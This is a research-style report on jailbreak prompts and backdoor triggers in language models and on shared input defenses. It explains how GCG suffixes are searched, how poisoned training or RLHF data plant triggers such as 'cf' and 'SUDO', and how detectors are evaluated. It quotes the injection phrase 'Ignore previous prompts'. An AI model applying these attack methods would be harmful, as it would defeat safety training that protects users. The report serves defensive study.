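# Using the same input defenses against jailbreak prompts and backdoor triggers

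## Jailbreak prompts, backdoor triggers and the defenses proposed for both

A jailbreak prompt is a text that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A backdoor is a hidden behavior trained into a model, and its trigger is the word, phrase, sentence structure or style in the input that switches the behavior on. Both attacks arrive in the text of a prompt, and researchers have proposed largely the same defenses against them. These defenses screen prompts for abnormal text, rewrite prompts before the model sees them, or run the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt. A model that somebody else trained may have both ordinary weaknesses and a planted one, so anyone who deploys such a model has reason to care whether evidence about one threat holds for the other.

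### Safety training and two ways past it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. That text contains a good deal of objectionable material, and the model at this stage has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, their comparisons train a second model that scores answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. When a user asks the finished chatbot for something harmful, it typically refuses, for example by apologizing and saying that it cannot help. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that public chatbots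 refuse direct requests for harmful content, and studied less direct ways of asking.

A safety-trained chatbot refuses a request for a plan to break into a secure network and steal data. When an attacker adds about twenty tokens of apparent gibberish to the end, a mixture of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code, the chatbot begins its reply with "Sure, here's a plan". *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives this example. The gibberish is an adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search found and that exploits a weakness in a model nobody has tampered with.

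Suppose instead that the attacker adds only "cf", a meaningless pair of letters that backdoor researchers often use as a trigger. An ordinary chatbot still refuses. A chatbot gives the plan if someone has poisoned its training data with harmful requests that contain "cf" and compliant answers to them. Without "cf", the poisoned chatbot also refuses. This is a safety backdoor, which some papers call backdoor unalignment. Much of the older backdoor research dealt with text classifiers, where the hidden behavior is a wrong label. For example, a backdoored spam filter passes any message that contains the trigger.

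The two fields share some terms, which can mislead readers. Jain and colleagues call their suffix a "trigger", although nobody trained the model to respond to it. In stricter usage, a "trigger" is an input that an attacker has trained the model to respond to, and a "suffix" is text that an attacker finds will work without changing the model.

### How an attacker finds a suffix

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreak scenarios by hand and tried them out. Zou and colleagues automated the process with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and most of the defenses discussed below have been tested against the suffixes it produces.

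GCG does not try to specify the whole harmful answer. It aims only at the opening words, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request, on the theory that a model which has started in this way will probably continue. The restatement matters. If "Sure" alone were the target, a suffix could succeed by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. In symbols, the search looks for the suffix that minimizes

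$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{target opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}),$$

so that a lower loss means a more probable compliant opening. Tokens are discrete, and a program cannot nudge one slightly in a better direction as it could with the brightness of a pixel. GCG therefore uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements look promising, tests a random sample of them exactly, keeps the best one and starts again. To obtain a universal string, one that works on many different requests, the attacker adds up the losses over many requests, and over more than one model if the string is to transfer.

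*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) estimates that GCG's search takes about 256,000 queries for a single suffix with the default settings. GCG produced harmful behavior in 99 of 100 cases on Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023. Suffixes found on open models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in up to 84% of cases, but on Claude in only 2.1%. The loss doesn't reward readable text, so the suffixes come out as gibberish. Jailbreaks written by people are readable, and this difference matters a great deal for filters.

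### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Here the work happens before anyone types a prompt. As Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, describe it, the attacker takes a portion of the training examples, inserts the trigger into them and pairs them with the output the attacker wants. The rest of the data stays clean. Training on the mixture yields parameters

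$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta),\,y_b)\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ a clean input with its correct output $y$, and $x^*$ an input that contains the trigger and goes with the attacker's output $y_b$. The second term ties the trigger to the hidden behavior. The first keeps everything else normal, which is why a test on clean inputs tells the buyer of a model so little. For a safety backdoor, $x^*$ is a harmful request with the trigger in it and $y_b$ is a compliant answer.

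Attackers usually plant backdoors through fine-tuning, but they can also use preference data. An attacker who contributes some of the human comparisons marks the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The scoring model learns this preference and then gives the language model high scores for complying when the trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues include reinforcement learning among the attack routes in their survey, with characters and whole sentences as triggers.

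Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that backdoor training shifts a model's attention weights away from the meaningful words of a sentence and concentrates them on the trigger. These weights govern how much each token draws on the others.

A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary sentence, a grammatical pattern or a writing style. Some early attacks inserted an innocuous sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes two attacks that insert nothing, so a defender has no string to cut out. *HiddenKiller* uses a rare grammatical pattern as its trigger, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and then the main clause. *StyleBkd* rewrites the text in the style of the Bible or of poetry.

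### Perplexity

Several of the defenses rest on one quantity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, write it as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right],$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token after seeing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10.

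Because dividing by $t$ averages over the whole prompt, a long suffix can raise perplexity much more than a one-word trigger, even if their tokens are equally improbable. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 10. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to 1,000. If the attacker adds just one token that improbable, it rises only to about 15.5.

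Some papers, including *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), report the logarithm of perplexity, so thresholds from different papers may be on different scales. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers typically use the model they are attacking, while defenders tend to use one common model for all prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) criticizes the usual measure partly because values from different models are not comparable.

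### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. The ASR is 80% if a chatbot complies with 80 out of 100 harmful requests that carry a suffix, or if a backdoored classifier gives the attacker's label to 80 out of 100 reviews that carry a trigger.

The two figures are less alike than they look, because deciding whether a chatbot's reply counts as compliance takes more judgment than checking for the attacker's label. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Such a rule can count a confused reply as a harmful one. Robey and colleagues found that the model often responded to heavily altered prompts by saying that the question was a series of unrelated words, which several automatic judges score as a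 jailbreak.

An ASR also has to be compared with the rate of compliance without the attack. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Vicuna complied with 5% of harmful requests without a suffix and 79% with one. Alpaca, which rarely refuses, went from 95% to 96%, so the suffix contributed almost nothing to its higher ASR.

Detectors need other measures because they give each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which to flag it. For example, a detector might score 20 clean prompts and 5 attacked ones. The attacked prompts score 1,200, 1,000, 700, 400 and 200. One clean prompt scores 900, another scores 300, and the other 18 score below 100.

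- AUROC is the chance that a random attacked input scores above a random clean one. There are 100 possible pairs here, and the attacked prompt has the higher score in 96 of them, so the AUROC is 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.
- TPR at 5% FPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches (the true positive rate) when the threshold lets it flag 5% of clean inputs (the false positive rate). With 20 clean prompts that allows one false alarm. A threshold just above 300 produces exactly one and catches 4 of the 5 attacks, which makes 80%.

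To avoid even the one false alarm, an operator has to raise the threshold above 900. The same detector then catches only 2 of 5 attacks, though its AUROC is still 0.96. For a defense that runs on ordinary traffic, the share of attacks caught at a fixed false alarm rate is usually more informative than the AUROC. A false alarm rate of 5% is a generous allowance, since it means 50,000 false alarms per million clean prompts.

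AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. These curves can differ greatly between perplexity detectors. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested one on malicious passages in a database from which a language model retrieves information. Any threshold that caught most of these passages also flagged a large fraction of the clean ones, probably because GPT-4 had written part of each malicious passage in fluent prose. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* tested another on 128 "fingerprints", secret prompts that let an owner recognize a copied model. A method based on GCG had generated these prompts, and perplexity separated them almost perfectly from real user queries.

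Researchers commonly fix the false alarm rate in advance, under various names. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits false alarms to 5% for a perplexity filter on model answers. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a paper on backdoors, uses "false rejection rate" for the share of clean inputs rejected and "false acceptance rate" for the share of attacks accepted, which is one minus the true positive rate.

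### The defenses and where they came from

A perplexity filter computes the perplexity of a whole prompt or of short windows within it, and rejects the prompt if the value is too high. A variant for backdoors deletes suspicious words and lets the rest through.

A paraphrase defense has another model rewrite the prompt to try to remove the attack string while keeping the meaning. Back-translation translates the text into another language and back for the same purpose.

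A perturbation defense runs the model on one or more copies of the prompt with characters or words inserted or replaced. It may combine the outputs by vote, which is called smoothing, or compare them, on the assumption that these changes affect attacked and clean inputs differently.

Versions of all three defenses appeared first for backdoors. STRIP, a detector that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, perturbs an input many times and checks whether the predictions stay suspiciously constant. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, November 2020) introduced a filter that removes any word whose deletion greatly lowers the sentence's perplexity under the language model GPT-2, such as "cf" in "I really love cf this 3D movie". In October 2021, Yang and colleagues proposed a perturbation detector that needs less computation because it makes only two predictions per input. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor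 Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (May 2023) tested back-translation through French alongside ONION. The protected models in these experiments were text classifiers for tasks such as sentiment analysis and offensive language detection.

GCG appeared in July 2023, and jailbreak researchers tried much the same ideas over about three months. Alon and Kamfonas tried perplexity in August. Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters and paraphrasing in September, and Robey and colleagues presented SmoothLLM, a vote over randomly altered copies, in October. The May 2025 version of *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* refers to perplexity filters as established defenses and cites the August and September papers for them.

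The 2023 papers hardly cite the backdoor work. Neither Alon and Kamfonas nor Jain and colleagues cite a backdoor paper. For earlier use of perplexity, Alon and Kamfonas cite a 2020 paper that minimized it to make attacks on grammatical parsers more fluent. Yet they computed perplexity with GPT-2, as Qi and colleagues had done three years earlier to find planted words. The June 2024 revision of the SmoothLLM paper cites no backdoor defense either. The closest work it cites is on smoothing against label-flipping, an attack that corrupts training labels.

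These authors mostly credit research on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model err, and especially research in computer vision. Jain and colleagues took their categories of defense from that field, and Robey and colleagues took randomized smoothing. The jailbreak and backdoor papers share at least one source, a 2019 paper by Wallace and colleagues that both Jain and colleagues and Yang and colleagues cite. It describes "universal adversarial triggers", strings found by search that mislead a model on almost any input. Reference lists show only what authors credited, not what they had read, but these lists suggest that the jailbreak defenses of 2023 were not deliberately adapted from backdoor research. Backdoor research also borrowed little from jailbreak research. The 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues cites SmoothLLM in its introduction, but as a reference for jailbreaking,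 which it lists as a separate vulnerability from backdoor attacks.

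## The case that they are one problem

Research on jailbreaks and research on backdoors developed mostly separately, but several research groups have argued that both study one kind of attack. A model's response depends on its input and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who wants a bad response can tamper with either or both, and on this view the choice is only a difference in method.

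### One loss, two things to change

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, made the argument for classifiers, such as those that screen for skin cancer. Their attacker wants the model to put certain inputs into a chosen class $c$. The loss $\ell$ is low when the model does so, and the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_0)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[\min_{x \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_0)} \ell(x, c;\, \theta)\Big].$$

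Here $x_0$ is the original input and $\theta_0$ the original model. The limit $\epsilon$ sets how far the attacker may move the input, and $\delta$ sets how far the altered model may depart from the original on inputs the attacker is not targeting. With $\delta = 0$ and a single input to attack, the formula describes an ordinary adversarial example. With $\epsilon = 0$ it describes pure poisoning, in which the model errs on unmodified inputs. A backdoor needs both limits to be above zero, and the same change must work on every input and always lead to the same class. Pang and colleagues therefore regard a trigger as a universal perturbation paired with a model prepared for it. In their experiments, altering the input and the model together made each alteration much more effective.

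Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, applied the same idea to text. Shouling Ji is an author of both papers. Jiang and colleagues write $A(x)$ for the altered text, $\Delta\theta$ for the change to the weights and $y$ for the output the model ought to give. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{A(x),\,\Delta\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(f(A(x);\, \theta + \Delta\theta),\, y\big)\big]$$

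under constraints that differ between the attacks. For an adversarial example $\Delta\theta = 0$, and the alteration is supposed to leave the meaning of the text intact. For a backdoor, $A(x)$ is the text with a small trigger added, and $\Delta\theta$ must keep the loss low on clean inputs so that nobody notices.

A jailbreak fits this formula if $y$ is the refusal. The fit is slightly loose because a nonsense reply is also far from a refusal and would count as a success. GCG avoids this problem by optimizing for a particular compliant opening.

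Jiang and colleagues also propose a common cause. They argue that a model encoding a text sometimes gives great weight to features that a human reader would ignore, either because the model is not robust or because someone has planted a backdoor in it. This describes the trigger "cf" well, and it also describes a gibberish suffix. Lyu's finding that backdoor training concentrates attention on the trigger is consistent with this account. It is less convincing for jailbreaks that people write by hand, such as an elaborate fictional scenario in which the harmful answer is part of the story, because the scenario works through its meaning and a human reader would not ignore it.

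### Prompt Trigger Attacks

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) groups backdoors, adversarial inputs and prompt injection into one class of attacks on language models, called Prompt Trigger Attacks. In prompt injection, inserted text such as "Ignore previous prompts" overrides the instructions the model was following. The paper uses "trigger" for the inserted text in all three attacks, while this report uses the neutral term "attack string".

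Let $x$ be a prompt, $t$ the attack string and $x^t = x \oplus t$ the prompt with the string inserted. By the definition of Lin and colleagues, inserting $t$ changes the model's response to one that serves the attacker. They add that masking a critical part of the string, meaning that a placeholder replaces some of its words, can bring the ordinary response back:

$$f(x^t \ominus S,\, \theta) \approx f(x,\, \theta),$$

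where $S$ is the set of masked words. A defender who doesn't know the string can still mask various words and watch for a sudden change in the response.

The joint objective of the attacks is

$$\theta^*, t^* = \arg\min_{\theta,\,t} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i \oplus t,\, \theta),\, y^t\big),$$

where $y^t$ is the output the attacker wants. Hardly any attacker minimizes over both. Someone who runs GCG against a finished model searches over $t$ and has to take $\theta$ as it is. Someone who plants "cf" trains $\theta$ and usually picks the string by hand. Lin and colleagues write out these cases separately in an appendix, and the backdoor version has an extra term for good behavior on clean data. They then present the joint minimum as a condition that any optimal attack must satisfy, which is too strong for an attacker who cannot touch the weights. The formula is better read as a family portrait: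 the attacks share a loss and differ in what the attacker is free to change.

From this setup comes the paper's main theoretical claim, Proposition 1. Take an attacked prompt and mask $m$ words in two different ways. The set $S_t$ includes at least one word of the attack string, and the set $S_x$ includes none. Under certain conditions there is a margin $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x^t \ominus S_t,\, \theta),\, y^t\big) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^t \ominus S_x,\, \theta),\, y^t\big) + \gamma.$$

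Masking part of the attack string makes the attacker's output less probable than masking the same number of other words does. For example, Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor for their tests that makes a chatbot apologize whenever "cf" appears. Suppose someone asks this chatbot for the capital of France and adds "cf". If a defender masks "cf", the chatbot answers the question, so the apology becomes improbable and its loss is high. If the defender masks "capital" instead, "cf" remains and the chatbot still apologizes.

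The conditions carry most of the weight. The proof treats the loss as a function $F$ of the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token. Let $Z_0$ be the logits for the attacked prompt and $\Delta_S$ the change in them when a defender masks $S$. The smoothness condition is that the gradient of $F$ changes at a rate of at most $H$. The other condition, which the paper calls directional sensitivity, is

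$$\langle \nabla F(Z_0),\, \Delta_{S_t} - \Delta_{S_x} \rangle \;\geq\; \gamma + \frac{H}{2}\left(\|\Delta_{S_t}\|^2 + \|\Delta_{S_x}\|^2\right).$$

The left side is a linear approximation of the difference between the two losses. The last term on the right is the largest possible error in that approximation. If the approximate difference exceeds this error by $\gamma$, the true difference is at least $\gamma$, which completes the proof.

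The proposition assumes something very close to what it concludes. An earlier version of the paper argued that the sensitivity follows from the attack itself, because optimization makes the model rely heavily on the string. In the current version, Lin and colleagues write that optimization alone does not imply this sensitivity, and they assume it separately. The assumption is also hard to satisfy with a large margin, because the inequality limits $\gamma$ to at most $\|\nabla F(Z_0)\|^2 / H$, and the gradient is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the attacker's output. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most successful attacks. The actual loss may still jump when a defender masks the right word, but only experiments can show whether it does.

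Some attack strings don't fit the pattern. Lin and colleagues note that masking part of a redundant string may not deactivate it. If either "cf" or "bb" activates a backdoor and a prompt contains both, masking "cf" alone has no effect. Safety backdoors cause a different problem. If the request is for a plan to break into a network, masking "network" leaves the trigger in place, and the model still complies. But it writes a different plan, so the loss on the original plan rises too, and the gap between masking the trigger and masking other words shrinks. When an attacker has rewritten the whole prompt in a particular style, there are no words outside the trigger to compare with, and Lin and colleagues say their method does not cover such attacks.

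### Universal jailbreaks as natural triggers

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the safety backdoor, whose trigger makes a model comply with any harmful request, and compares jailbreaks to it. A universal suffix has the same effect on a model that nobody has poisoned. So does a universal template, such as a series of harmful questions with compliant answers that the attacker places before the real request. Yi and colleagues conclude that such a suffix or template is essentially a "natural trigger", and that popular jailbreaks are "natural backdoors".

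The idea has a precedent in work on classifiers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a model trained normally on clean data. A fixed transformation makes the model misclassify any input, although people still see the right class. The paper's hypothesis is that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts, in language models as well as in image models. In one example, a small patch that fools a normally trained image classifier looks much like the patches attackers plant.

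*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) takes the opposite position on much the same facts. It classifies the "universal adversarial triggers" of Wallace and colleagues as universal perturbations, not backdoors, because they work on uncontaminated models. Part of the disagreement is over the word "backdoor", since nobody disputes that a universal suffix and a planted trigger have the same effect but different histories. But the paper also points out a practical consequence of the history, which is that an attacker with access to training can use a much smaller pattern, as small as one pixel in images. The small natural patch shows that size does not cleanly separate the two, at least for images. In the text examples so far, the difference is large, with a planted trigger of two letters and a universal suffix of about twenty tokens of gibberish.

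The natural-trigger argument leads to a testable prediction. If universality is what makes a jailbreak resemble a backdoor, a defense designed for safety backdoors should catch universal strings more easily than strings tailored to a single request. Yi and colleagues found this with BEAT, their detector that checks whether an input also weakens the model's refusal of a second, unrelated harmful request. Its AUROC was 0.97 for universal GCG suffixes and 0.91 for request-specific ones.

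This supports using one tool on both threats, but it is weaker support for the idea that the threats are alike inside the model. A universal string works on many requests by definition, so it will tend to work on the second request too, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this of a tailored string. The result would look the same even if a suffix and a trigger acted on the model in entirely different ways.

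### Why a defense might not need to know the difference

If these researchers are right, a tool that acts only on the input need not know how the attack string got its power. Jiang and colleagues make the reasoning explicit. In principle, a defender could look for weights that hold up against the worst possible combination of $A(x)$ and $\Delta\theta$, but they consider that problem too hard and too expensive. They leave the weights alone and look for a rewriting function $R$ that undoes the alteration:

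$$R^* = \arg\min_{R} \max_{A(x),\,\Delta\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(f(R(A(x));\, \theta + \Delta\theta),\, y\big)\big].$$

$R$ takes only text. They do not solve this problem exactly either, and approximate $R^*$ with paraphrasing, summarization and back-translation.

If $R$ works perfectly, it returns the harmful request without the attack string. An unpoisoned chatbot refuses that request because of its safety training. A chatbot with a safety backdoor also refuses it, because the attacker trained it to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The attacker did this to keep the backdoor hidden, but it also lets the defender ignore $\Delta\theta$ once the string is gone.

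A shared defense is also attractive in practice because a company that deploys a model from an outside source doesn't know which attack to expect. Jiang and colleagues point out that running a separate defense for every kind of attack may be expensive for the company, while an attacker can easily switch methods.

The three approaches lead to different expectations about which defenses will work against both threats. If Jiang and colleagues are right, rewriting the input should work against both as long as the attack string is not part of the core meaning. If the Prompt Trigger Attack definition is apt, altering the prompt should expose both, provided the alteration reaches a critical part of the string. If the natural-trigger argument holds, backdoor detectors should also work on universal jailbreaks, but less well on tailored ones.

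The same defense may still work better against jailbreak prompts than against backdoor triggers, or the reverse. The maximum in the formula for $R^*$ runs over every permitted pair of $A(x)$ and $\Delta\theta$, so a good $R$ must handle the worst pair. For example, a rewriter that removes gibberish but preserves the style of the Bible may defeat every GCG suffix and leave a style trigger intact. The rewriter needs no information about $\Delta\theta$ to run, but whether the preserved style triggers a backdoor depends on $\Delta\theta$.

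### The same definition, different symptoms

A filter or detector looks for some measurable sign of an attack, but the shared formulas do not determine what that sign is, because $t$ can be a word, a paragraph of fiction or a string of punctuation. GCG produces gibberish, whereas a poisoner can choose the string first and train the model to respond to it. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* describes its triggers as natural, readable sentences. The two attackers may reach an equally low loss with strings of very different perplexity.

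Jailbreaks and backdoors also look like one problem in how they respond to random changes. The backdoor detector STRIP looks for predictions that stay unusually stable when the input is changed, while Proposition 1 concerns attacked prompts whose output is unusually easy to disturb. Both can be true of the same trigger, because the result depends on whether the change hits the attack string. If a tool replaces 4 random words in a 40-word prompt, it misses a one-word trigger 90% of the time, and the attack looks stable. If 20 of the 40 words are an adversarial suffix, the tool leaves the suffix untouched only about 5% of the time.

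Even among backdoors, the sign that reveals an attack can differ. Yi and colleagues tried a variant of STRIP on a Llama model with a safety backdoor. They appended a harmless question about learning to fly a kite to various prompts and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the reply shifted. The shifts overlapped heavily for prompts with and without the trigger, so stability could not distinguish them. This is probably because STRIP was designed for triggers that force one fixed label, while the trigger of a safety backdoor only unlocks compliance and the reply still depends on the rest of the prompt.

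In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues compared the two attacks by planting backdoors in image classifiers with six methods, then trying to turn both clean and triggered images into adversarial examples. Triggered images took more steps to convert. After conversion, the classifier gave at least 40% of them their true label, as if the adversarial change had canceled the trigger. Yin and colleagues suggest that the trigger creates a strong link between an image and the attacker's label, and that once the adversarial change breaks this link, the model responds to the image's content again. The experiment isn't direct evidence about language models, but it does show that two attacks that fit a single formula can behave differently, and even work against each other, in the same model.

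The framework of Pang and colleagues gives a reason to expect such differences. To succeed, an attacker must sacrifice either fidelity, by changing the input more, or specificity, by changing the model more. An attacker who cannot alter the weights has only the prompt to work with, while a poisoner has already changed the model and can use a short, ordinary string as the trigger. If this framework is right, a tool that inspects only the prompt should usually find more evidence of an attack in a GCG prompt than in a triggered request, even though both attackers minimize the same kind of loss.

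## The case that they are two problems

The shared formulas describe what both attackers want the model to do but not how each attacker achieves it, and the case for two problems rests on that difference in method. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models* (Sun, 2020) names two differences between backdoors and adversarial examples. A backdoor attacker has to control part of the training process, and the trigger works only on the poisoned model. The first difference gives the attacker far more choice about what the attack string looks like. The second lets researchers check whether a string works because of poisoning.

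### What each attacker has to work with

An attacker who writes a jailbreak prompt starts with a finished model and can look for another string if the operator blocks one. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who instead poisons the human comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the word "SUDO" as the trigger. The finished chatbot complied with harmful requests that contained "SUDO", even on topics absent from its training data. But this attacker has to choose the word before training, and would have to tamper with the training data again to replace it if somebody discovered it.

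The table has two columns for backdoors because a safety backdoor serves the same purpose as a jailbreak, while a classical backdoor does not.

| | Jailbreak prompt | Safety backdoor | Classical backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the weights | None | Through training data, or directly | Through training data, or directly |
| When the attacker fixes the string | After training, and can change it | Before or during training | Before or during training |
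| Who knows the string | The attacker, and anyone who repeats the search | Normally only the attacker | Normally only the attacker |
| Effect on an unpoisoned model | Works | Should do nothing | Should do nothing |
| Inputs it must work on | One request is enough | Usually any harmful request | Usually any input |
| What the attacker gets | An answer the model would refuse | An answer the model would refuse | A fixed label or text |

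To test a defense against jailbreaks, a defender can run GCG and collect suffixes much like an attacker's, but there is no comparable way to produce a backdoor trigger that someone else chose in secret. The person who types the trigger may not know it either. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker sets off from backdoors triggered by common words, which ordinary users set off and then receive propaganda or misinformation. In the second case, a filter that rejects the prompt blocks the victim of the attack.

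The row on inputs describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. Jailbreaks often need tuning for each prompt, according to *bi-GRPO* (2025), a paper on planting safety backdoors, but universal suffixes do not. Backdoors can also be narrow. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, the attack worked with 3% of the data poisoned instead of 5%, but it had limited effect on other harmful topics.

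### Choosing the string first

Let $W(\theta)$ be the set of strings that make a model with weights $\theta$ comply with a harmful request. A jailbreak attacker has to find a string $t$ that is already in $W(\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ are the model's current weights. A backdoor attacker can pick $t$ first and then train the model to weights $\theta_p$ for which $t \in W(\theta_p)$.

Suppose both attackers want a short string that reads like normal English. This makes the jailbreak attacker's search harder, because the string must meet this condition and also work. The planter simply starts from a string that meets it. People write readable jailbreaks, so $W(\theta_0)$ contains some readable strings, but they have to discover which wording works on a particular model.

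Experiments suggest that a planter can use almost any text as a trigger. Besides "SUDO", Rando and Tramèr tried six triggers on the scoring model, including a single dollar sign, a row of question marks and "BeHarmfulNow", and all worked about equally well. Sun planted "wow!", "oh my god!" and "kidding me!" in a film review classifier and reached an ASR of 100%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than one percentage point. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* replaced ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin one. A reader sees nothing odd, but the model receives an unrecognized token. Poisoning 3% of the training data gave an ASR of at least 97% in a toxic-comment detector.

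A trigger does not have to be a string. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) planted backdoors through poisoned test questions that developers might reuse as training data. The attack success rate was 86.4% when the trigger consisted of invisible characters and 99.2% when it was the topic of AI. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work that spread the pieces of a trigger over a whole conversation.

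This freedom to choose a trigger has limits. Sun points out that a misspelled word may not work if the model treats all unknown words alike, and that a word such as "not" is unsuitable because it changes the meaning of the text. When a trigger is defined by an idea, the model can also learn to respond to more than the phrases it was trained on. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a model trained to respond to a set of phrases for one concept came to respond to prominent US political figures in general. The planter also needs access to training. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt Rando and Tramèr's scoring model, but the backdoor carried over to the finished chatbot only when about 5% were poisoned, which they think is probably impractical for a real attacker.

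An input defense's performance on GCG suffixes is weak evidence of how well it will handle backdoor triggers. The GCG optimizer has to accept whatever strings work against the model, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger freely.

### Running the trigger on a clean model

If a trigger works because the model was poisoned, it should do nothing to an unpoisoned model. Researchers can check this with a clean-model control, in which they train a second model the same way on clean data and give it the same triggered inputs.

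An input filter that looks for jailbreak prompts would let the backdoor trigger "SUDO" through. Rando and Tramèr found that adding the word to prompts did not make an unpoisoned chatbot any more harmful. Their unpoisoned scoring model preferred the safer answer in about 73% of cases with or without "SUDO". When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the figure was 74% without the word and 28% with it.

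Some of the best-known triggers in text classification do much worse. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran the control on three kinds of trigger: inserted words, a grammatical pattern, and a writing style, such as poetic or biblical. The table gives the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label, as a range over the models and styles tested.

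| Trigger | Task | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Film reviews, offensive language | 8–9% | 100% |
| Grammatical pattern | Offensive language, news topics | 4–6% | 94–99% |
| Grammatical pattern | Film reviews | 25–48% | 93–98% |
| Writing style | Film reviews | 79–85% | 90–98% |
| Writing style | News topics | 80–87% | 94–98% |
| Writing style | Hate speech | 88–91% | 90–94% |

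Most of the texts rewritten in a new style fooled a classifier that had not been trained on the trigger. A paper that reported only the last column would omit this and make all three attacks look like strong backdoors. Shen and colleagues offer two explanations. Rewriting can produce text so unlike the training data that the classifier gets it wrong even without a backdoor, and by their measure this was true of 21% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry. Rewriting can also change what a review says, so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

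They therefore propose to report the attack success rate difference, or ASRD:

$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \big|\mathrm{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\big|,$$

where $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ the clean one and $T_p$ the set of triggered test inputs. For style triggers the difference ranged from 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. For the grammatical pattern it was 45 to 73 points on film reviews and 88 to 95 points on the other two tasks.

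The ASRD can understate a backdoor, however, because it excludes texts that would have fooled the clean model anyway. In one test with the Bible style, the ASR rose from 80.0% on the clean model to 97.8% on the poisoned one. That is 17.8 points out of a possible 20, so the poisoned model had learned the trigger well. On hate speech, one style added only 0.2 points when more than 9 were available, so the planted backdoor contributed almost nothing.

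The control complicates the case for treating the two threats separately. When a defense stops a style attack on a text classifier, much of what it stops is ordinary adversarial error, even if the paper calls the attack a backdoor. We may learn more about unpoisoned models than about triggers from such a result.

The control also cannot show that a clean model is free of backdoor-like behavior. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that almost any chatbot will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". The mechanism resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it and users don't object to it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes unwanted natural backdoors that arise in models that process computer code because of accidental correlations in normal training data.

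### The search for planted strings

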